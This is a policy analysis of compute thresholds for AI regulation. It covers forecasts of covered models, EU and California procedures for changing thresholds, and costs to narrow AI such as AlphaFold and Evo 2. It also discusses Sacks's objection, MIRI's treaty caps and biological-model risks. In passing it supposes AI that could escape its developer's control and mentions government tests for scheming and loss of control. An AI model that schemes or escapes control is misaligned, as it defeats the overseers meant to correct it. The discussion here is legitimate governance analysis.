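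Evidence about models trained with a given amount of computation goes out of date as training methods improve. Tests in 2024 might have shown that models trained with 10^25 operations were safe. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with the same number of operations in 2027 would have abilities that took 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 2024. A regulator who raised the threshold based on the old tests would exempt new models that nobody had tested. It would be safer to exempt the older models by name or date, and to test some new models trained with the same amount of computation before raising the threshold for everyone.

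### Fixed and relative thresholds

A legislature could also define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. For example, the law might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator would set the threshold at the start of each quarter, so developers would know which threshold applied to the runs they were about to begin.

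Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover by 2028. They assumed total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. They then ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the share used by the largest run.

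The table gives their median forecasts, with a 90% range for 2028. The fixed-threshold rows include all models released by the end of the year, while the relative-threshold rows include only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Range for 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 10^25, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Fixed at 10^26, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
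| Fixed at 10^27, running total | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within about 3 times the largest run, new models | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 3–17 |
| Within 10 times the largest run, new models | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

Subtracting one year's total from the next allows a rough comparison. In 2028 the EU's threshold would cover about 48 new models and California's about 34. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover about 15, and that number would stay nearly constant from year to year, so a regulator could plan how many staff it needed.

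When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the true numbers always fell within their 90% ranges, though sometimes close to the edge. This was a fairly easy test, because they had based the method partly on data from those years. Erben and colleagues found far more uncertainty, with projections of the number of models above 10^25 ranging from 25 to 2,007 for dates up to August 2026.

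The forecasts also do not show how many models the laws will cover. Some models will be available only in China, and the AI Act may not apply to image or video generators, but companies that modify a large model may take on duties of their own. The forecasts date from April 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If other companies also use less compute to train their new models, fewer models will cross the fixed thresholds.

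A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady by exempting ever larger models. In the median forecast, three models exceed 10^28 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would then be above 10^27 operations. It would exempt a model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations, which is nine times California's present threshold. Better methods would also make that model more capable than one trained with the same compute today. A relative threshold may suit a regulator who wants early warning, but it would be a poor way to track who can build a model that helps with a biological weapon.

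Setting the threshold this way also requires knowing how large the largest run was. If the record in late 2026 was 10^27 operations, as Sacks's remark suggests, the threshold would be 10^26. If no run had gone far above 10^26, it would be about 10^25. Companies do not publish enough information to settle this, and Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. For example, a company could raise the threshold by announcing one enormous run, which would exempt its own smaller models and everyone else's.

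Another proposal would adjust the threshold as methods improve, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of 10^25 operations of "2023-level effective compute". Effective compute is the amount a developer would have needed to get the same performance with the methods of a chosen year. By 2026, this threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 actual operations if methods improved threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10^22 if they improved sixfold a year.

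This eightfold difference shows how much would depend on an estimate that researchers still dispute. Officials would also have to decide whether to measure performance by prediction error or practical test scores. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is useful inside companies, which have the necessary data, but advise regulators not to use it yet.

### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend certain details of a law without a new law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to adjust a threshold's value and also replace the measure it uses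 if that measure no longer works. The Commission's powers give it some of this flexibility.

The Commission could cite the Act to support either raising or lowering the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that better hardware only lets more developers reach it, which is a reason to raise it. They also read the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to the most advanced models at the time, so the threshold should change as those models do.

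California is likely to be slower. Its Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of a frontier model each year, but only the legislature can change the statute. If the legislature acted on the January 2027 recommendations and followed the same calendar as for SB 53, a new threshold would apply from January 2028. In the year between, the compute needed for a given ability could have fallen by another factor of three to six. New York's legislature would have to act separately.

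California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the bill's compute thresholds, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The article suggests that Congress could give a federal agency similar power and let it put urgent changes into effect before inviting public comments. It also recommends reviews on a fixed schedule, citing a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline.

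Faster changes to the threshold make planning harder for developers. A company could start a six-month run below the threshold and finish above it because the regulator lowered it during the run. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, supported by permanent staff who follow technical progress. They also recommend that the regulator publish the range in which it expects to set future thresholds. The largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator that wanted to cover only the frontier would have to allow for their size roughly doubling between reviews.

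### Correcting errors one model at a time

A regulator can correct some errors without changing the threshold for everyone. A developer that successfully contests the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk can stop the extra tests and relax its precautions. If a developer wants to contest the presumption before training, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the model's design with those of existing models.

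The Commission can also designate individual models, which provides a second trigger for dangerous models below the threshold. It considers a model's abilities, training data, number of users and other criteria. It presumes a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use it. Erben and colleagues say the compute threshold need not be perfect because the Commission has this power. A measure of company size, such as revenue, could serve as another trigger.

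These two corrections will not work equally well. A developer whose harmless model is above the threshold has good reason to tell the Commission, but a developer with a dangerous model below it has no reason to volunteer for more regulation. The Commission can ask any developer of a general-purpose model for technical documents, which must include the compute used, but it has to know which developers to ask. It could start with those whose models score unusually high on public tests given their reported compute. Erben and colleagues recommend this comparison for catching false reports.

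Under California's SB 53, a developer cannot exempt a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by presenting evidence that it is harmless, and no state agency can designate a dangerous model below that threshold as covered.

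## Would such rules hold back useful narrow AI?

Critics fear that a computing threshold like California's, which has no exceptions for harmless models, will deprive society of useful products, including narrow AI that could never help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. Nobody can say in advance how much computing a better cancer test or a safer car will need. The public usually hears about it when a model causes harm, but patients never learn that a law stopped a company from building a model that would have found a new drug. Legislators may therefore keep a rule that does more harm than good.

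The objection covers several effects. A narrow model might use enough compute to cross the threshold. A narrow product might depend on a general-purpose model that the law delays or blocks, and a firm that adapts such a model might take on the legal duties of the model's developer. Paperwork and legal uncertainty might discourage small developers. Under a treaty that monitors chips, inspectors might also visit people whose computing has little to do with AI.

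### How much compute narrow systems use

The table compares six published systems with thresholds at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

| System | Purpose | Training compute | Thresholds exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 3.0 × 10^21 | None |
| GraphCast (2023) | Forecasts the weather | 8.5 × 10^21 | None |
| GAIA-1 (2023) | Generates driving video | 1.7 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
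| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together | 5.5 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designs proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Analyses and generates DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 |

EvolutionaryScale published the total for its model, ESM3. Evo 2's developers trained 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. The other four figures are estimates based on the chips and training times that the developers reported, assuming 40% utilisation. For example, Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 64 chips, each capable of up to 123 trillion operations per second. GraphCast's figure is below the 10^22 threshold but would exceed it at 47% utilisation.

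Wayve, a British self-driving company, built GAIA-1 to produce realistic scenes for training and testing driving software. GAIA-1 does not drive a car itself, and Waymo and Tesla do not appear to have published training totals for the systems that drive their cars. All six systems date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be larger.

None of the six reaches the European threshold for systemic risk, and the largest used about one forty-fifth of the compute needed to reach California's. The six would also be exempt because both laws apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission treats even a weather model trained with over a hundred times GraphCast's compute as narrow.

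The European exemption could become less clear for driving models. A successor to GAIA-1 trained with six times its compute would exceed 10^23 operations and generate video, which would meet both of the Commission's conditions for a general-purpose model. Although the model would still do only one job, its developer would have to argue that it was narrow.

Some American bills give narrow AI less protection. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines an advanced system only by whether its training took more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to put such systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. If the training compute of the largest narrow models grew fourfold a year, as it has for the largest AI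 models in general, a successor to the DNA model Evo 2 would cross this threshold in late 2027. The department would then have to test it for scheming and loss of control, unless Congress had approved a new definition by joint resolution.

MIRI's draft treaty has no general exemption for narrow AI, so it would affect such systems immediately. GAIA-1 and AlphaFold 3 would have needed approval and supervision, and ESM3 and Evo 2 would have been illegal without a special exception. ESM3 used only about 7% more training compute than the cap allows. Its developers could have trained it on slightly less data, probably with little loss, since scaling laws predict only a small increase in error. Evo 2's developers would have had to cut their training compute by more than half.

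### Products that rely on a general-purpose model

Many narrow products use general-purpose models. A company might build a tool that writes up doctors' notes, for example, by giving such a model instructions and access to a hospital's software. The company trains little or nothing itself, but a rule that delays the underlying model also delays improvements to the tool.

Most of the delays under discussion are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that his company had put off pre-training a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safety. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the maker of a medical tool, a six-week delay would postpone about a ninth of a year's progress in the underlying model, and the company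 could keep selling the tool with the existing model in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The wait would delay those successors, but it need not delay narrow products, since a hospital could use the new model while its developer was still barred from using it for AI research.

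Losing a model already in use would be more disruptive. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that a government agency could, in extreme cases, restrict access to models that developers have already released. The agency could also stop a developer from releasing further covered models until the developer corrected a violation. If a firm lost access to the model it had tested in a medical tool, it would have to test the tool again before switching to another supplier.

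In June 2026, the federal government used export controls, rather than a compute threshold, against two of Anthropic's models, and the company cut off all their users, including any who were running narrow products. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that this improvised intervention permanently damaged confidence in American technology. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models quickly, but through a formal process that companies could promptly challenge in court. If he is right, a well-designed law could make the supply of models more predictable for the firms that build on them.

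Developers may also pass the cost of complying on to customers. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue that spends $5 million on tests, audits and reports could recover the whole cost by raising prices 1%. Customers may also have some extra legal work. Baker Botts advises companies that buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, because it expects such requirements to shape future contracts.

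### Firms that adapt a model

A firm that trains a general-purpose model further for a particular job has more reason to worry, because a law might treat it as the developer of a new model. In Europe this is unlikely for most firms, because they take on a developer's duties only if their training uses more than a third of the original compute. If a firm trains all the model's parameters in the usual way, compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so reaching that threshold would take about a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

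For example, a hospital might fine-tune Meta's Llama 3 8B on a million patient records averaging 2,000 tokens each. One pass through these 2 billion tokens takes about 10^20 operations. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and the hospital would take on a developer's duties only if it trained on a third as many. That is 5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 times as many as its records contain. The hospital would still have to obey medical and privacy law.

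The hospital's project would also be well below MIRI's limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. Training even the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same records would take about 5 × 10^21 operations and need no approval.

The treaty would be much harder on firms that specialise a model through reinforcement learning. A company that used 8 × 10^23 operations to train a model on that model's attempts at legal or medical problems would be at eight times the limit. If the original model had taken 9 × 10^24 operations to train, the same company would be well below Europe's threshold of one-third of that amount, or 3 × 10^24.

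### Fixed costs and legal doubt

Rules can burden small developers more than large ones, because writing a safety plan or hiring an auditor costs much the same whatever the size of the model. If the duties cost $1 million per model, they would add 0.7% to the chip rental for a training run of 10^26 operations at 2024 prices, 7% for 10^25, about 70% for 10^24, and 700% for 10^23.

A low threshold can do harm even if the duties look light. MIRI's proposal would supervise training runs starting at 10^22 operations, which cost only about $14,000 in chip rental. A university laboratory planning such a run could comply easily only if approval were quick and the forms were simple.

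Uncertainty about whether the rules apply can add to the cost. A start-up could train a medical language model with just over 10^23 operations for about $140,000, then need a lawyer to determine whether it counts as general-purpose under EU rules. If so, the start-up would have to meet the basic duties but not carry out the tests for systemic risk. Even so, it might decide to use an existing model instead.

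No published study appears to have measured what the EU's rules for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 have cost developers, or to have documented a narrow AI project that a developer abandoned because of them. This does not show that the costs are low, because California's law and the Commission's enforcement powers have both been in effect for less than a year, and companies have little reason to announce projects they never started.

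Companies have withheld products for other legal reasons. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU, blaming the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute was over whether data protection law allowed it to train on Europeans' data. Legal doubt can therefore keep a model from European users, but this case is weak evidence of how compute thresholds would affect releases.

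When the Commission published its original proposal in 2021, it also estimated the cost of the proposed rules for uses of AI. Bringing a high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance would cost an estimated €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those rules would apply to many medical and hiring tools, however little compute they used. Replacing compute thresholds with rules for uses could therefore increase the burden on narrow AI.

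Researchers could look for some of the missing evidence by checking whether an unusual number of training runs stop just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, as might happen if developers were avoiding regulation. Economists look for similar clusters of incomes just below the point where a tax rises. Researchers would need accurate figures for the operations used in each run, which most AI companies keep secret, and they would have to rule out other explanations. For example, Anthropic may have kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 operations because larger runs were not worth the money.

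### Sacks's objection to a line at 10^25

David Sacks objected to Anthropic's proposed federal law on 30 November 2026, EconoTimes reports. He argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost of a threshold at 10^25 operations more easily than smaller developers and so gain an advantage. He had earlier argued that focused models put pressure on the big companies with lower prices and quicker answers, so a law that weakened the developers of these models could also hurt customers.

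Sacks had made related complaints for months. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, and to stop asking for outside evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". In October he said some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

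Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller developers of narrow AI because it has a second condition, yearly AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion. A start-up without large revenues would have to spend more than $1 billion a year on research before the rules applied to it, about 70 times the $14 million rental cost of a training run of 10^25 operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply only to developers above both thresholds, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* says the combined test would cover a small number of companies.

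EconoTimes does not mention the company-size condition in its account of Sacks's argument. The condition largely answers that argument for the framework, but Sacks's October complaint was about the draft bill, which may be worded differently. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the bill translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. According to thezvi, he responded publicly to four main criticisms of the bill, none of which was about small companies.

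Sacks may be referring to the industry's growth when he says "eventually." The framework would raise the revenue threshold with inflation, but more companies will pass it as AI sales grow. A yearly review could correct for this or make the criteria stricter. Even so, most start-ups never earn $500 million a year, so his warning about most of Silicon Valley seems greatly exaggerated unless the bill drops the size condition.

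The framework could still cover a large company that makes only narrow AI, because its scope provisions refer to "AI models" above 10^25 operations and do not expressly require them to be general-purpose. A self-driving car company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research and trained one very large model could meet both the spending and computing conditions. It would then have to test that model for risks such as helping with biological weapons or automating AI research, even if the model could only drive. The company could afford the tests, but they would be a waste of money. Congress could avoid this by limiting the law to general-purpose models, as the state laws do.

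Sacks's objection applies better to some other laws. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's size, so a start-up that spent $14 million on one would have to comply with the systemic-risk duties unless it successfully contested the presumption. Biometric Update mentions no company-size condition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill either, though a run above that bill's threshold costs about ten times as much. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead base its audit and assessment requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

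### Exceptions under a training cap

A cap can stop a useful model altogether, so its effect on narrow AI depends heavily on exceptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, has the same training limits as MIRI's later agreement and explains in more detail how developers could get permission to exceed them.

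A new international agency would run the system. By a two-thirds vote, its 15-member council could approve exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the agency's director-general considered safe. The council could let a group of projects exceed 10^24 operations under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The first kind of exception could have allowed ESM3, and the second could have made AlphaFold 3 easier to approve.

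Without an exception, a developer planning a run in the supervised range would have to report it first. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review any number of times. Countries could appeal against excessive delays. AlphaFold 3's training took about 20 days, so even a prompt review could take longer than the training.

Officials would also have to judge which models were really medical. A system that finds tumours in X-rays is easy to classify, but one that reads a patient's history, searches the scientific literature, plans treatment and explains its reasons has many of the abilities of a general-purpose assistant. If the exception covered such a system, a developer could use medicine as a reason to train a much more capable general model, but excluding it might deprive patients of one of the most useful kinds of medical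 AI.

Even an approved developer might not be allowed to use a new training method. MIRI expects inspectors to compare supervised runs with a list of methods that existed before the agreement, to prevent the use of forbidden research. But progress in narrow AI often depends on new designs. DeepMind, for example, replaced much of AlphaFold 2's design when it built AlphaFold 3. Under the agreement, a team planning a similar redesign would have to persuade officials that the new method would not also improve general-purpose AI.

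Most of the lost benefits would probably be those of better general-purpose models. MIRI acknowledges that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". It says the main goal is to let people have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. People could still use older models, and companies could keep building narrow products on them. These older models include open ones such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI estimates took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, respectively.

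Narrow AI could replace only some of the improvements that society would give up under such rules. AlphaFold succeeded partly because it could learn from protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting, and many useful problems have no comparable dataset. General-purpose models can help with work that nobody designed them for. The Business Times reports that they now find security flaws and propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. An exception for medicine or driving would not preserve that kind of progress.

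Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states could build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, thinks slowing development is not enough. A much higher cap would reduce the conflict between these aims. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations is about 450 times Evo 2's training compute, so it would affect none of the narrow systems in the table and would leave room for further progress in general-purpose models.

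### The dispute over eight GPUs

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggested international monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than eight of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs) of 2024. Developers use these chips, such as Nvidia's H100, for AI. Critics summarised this as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, which sounds like a threat to gamers and small laboratories. Defenders replied that the proposal would allow larger groups as long as inspectors could check how they were used.

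Part of the confusion comes from the word "GPU", which most people associate with gaming computers. But an H100 costs about $30,000, and eight cost about $240,000. The book's online material added to the confusion by comparing H100s with the central processors in consumer computers, which are far slower at AI work. A critic pointed out that gaming GPUs were a fairer comparison. One of the material's writers accepted that gaming GPUs would run into the limits first, but defended the comparison with ordinary computers. He argued that losing the best gaming cards would be tolerable, whereas banning laptops would be very damaging or impossible.

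He also estimated that some desktop GPUs sold for AI often come within a factor of three of data-centre chips on most performance measures, and he expected the treaty to control them. The critics were therefore right that the rule would affect some chips individuals can buy. But a single desktop card with a third of an H100's useful speed would take about two and a half years to reach 10^22 operations, the threshold at which supervision of training begins. MIRI chose that threshold partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

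Eight H100s are enough for some important narrow AI. At the speed Meta achieved, they could do the computation used to train AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days, though AlphaFold 3 would take about 200. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It doubles the limit to 16 H100s, which the book says is probably still safe for some time.

Universities and scientific institutes would be more likely to exceed the limit than gamers. The treaty counts chips in the same place as one group, such as three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. Two university departments that shared a building could therefore fall under the rule even if they never worked together. The treaty also lists "every supercomputer" as an example, and many research institutes use supercomputers for weather forecasts and physics simulations as well as AI.

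Those institutes could continue their work, but only in facilities that inspectors monitored. Under the treaty, countries should also avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated computers. Separating them could be expensive when a supercomputer uses both in the same calculation. This cost would fall on work that has no connection with superintelligence, and exempting a particular training run would not remove it.

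### Biological models below the general thresholds

Some narrow models may need more regulation than compute thresholds provide, because they could help someone design a pathogen. Training ESM3 took about a hundredth of the operations needed to reach California's threshold, and neither the EU's systemic-risk rules nor the American state laws would cover ESM3 or Evo 2.

As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But they published the weights, so other people could train the model on the missing data. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The experiment shows that a narrow model far below the general thresholds can help design a working virus. It does not show that an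 amateur could make a dangerous one, because these viruses cannot infect people and expert biologists chose and tested the designs.

A separate threshold for biology would regulate some narrow AI on purpose. The 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set one at 10^23 operations, which would have covered ESM3 and Evo 2. Scientists also use these models to design medicines and study genetic disease, and a university group could train a model above the threshold on rented chips for about $140,000. A short report would be a reasonable burden on such a group, but a yearly audit might cost more than training the model.

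Compute is also a poor guide to danger within biology. A large model trained on plant genomes could cross the threshold while a smaller one trained on human viruses stayed below it. Lawmakers could base the rule on training data as well as the number of operations, and require tests only from developers who used data on dangerous pathogens. Officials would have to define those data carefully, because vaccine researchers need them too.

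Governments can also prepare for a biological attack without knowing which model helped to plan it. The second part of Anthropic's framework recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and other measures that would help "wherever the capability originates". These measures would protect people against attacks planned with small or foreign models, and place no duty on anyone who trains narrow AI.

MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but it would cover ESM3 and Evo 2 even without a special threshold for biology. An exception for medical technology could allow developers to train even larger biological models. The agency would then have to check each model both for the ability to help people develop pathogens and for signs of dangerous general intelligence.
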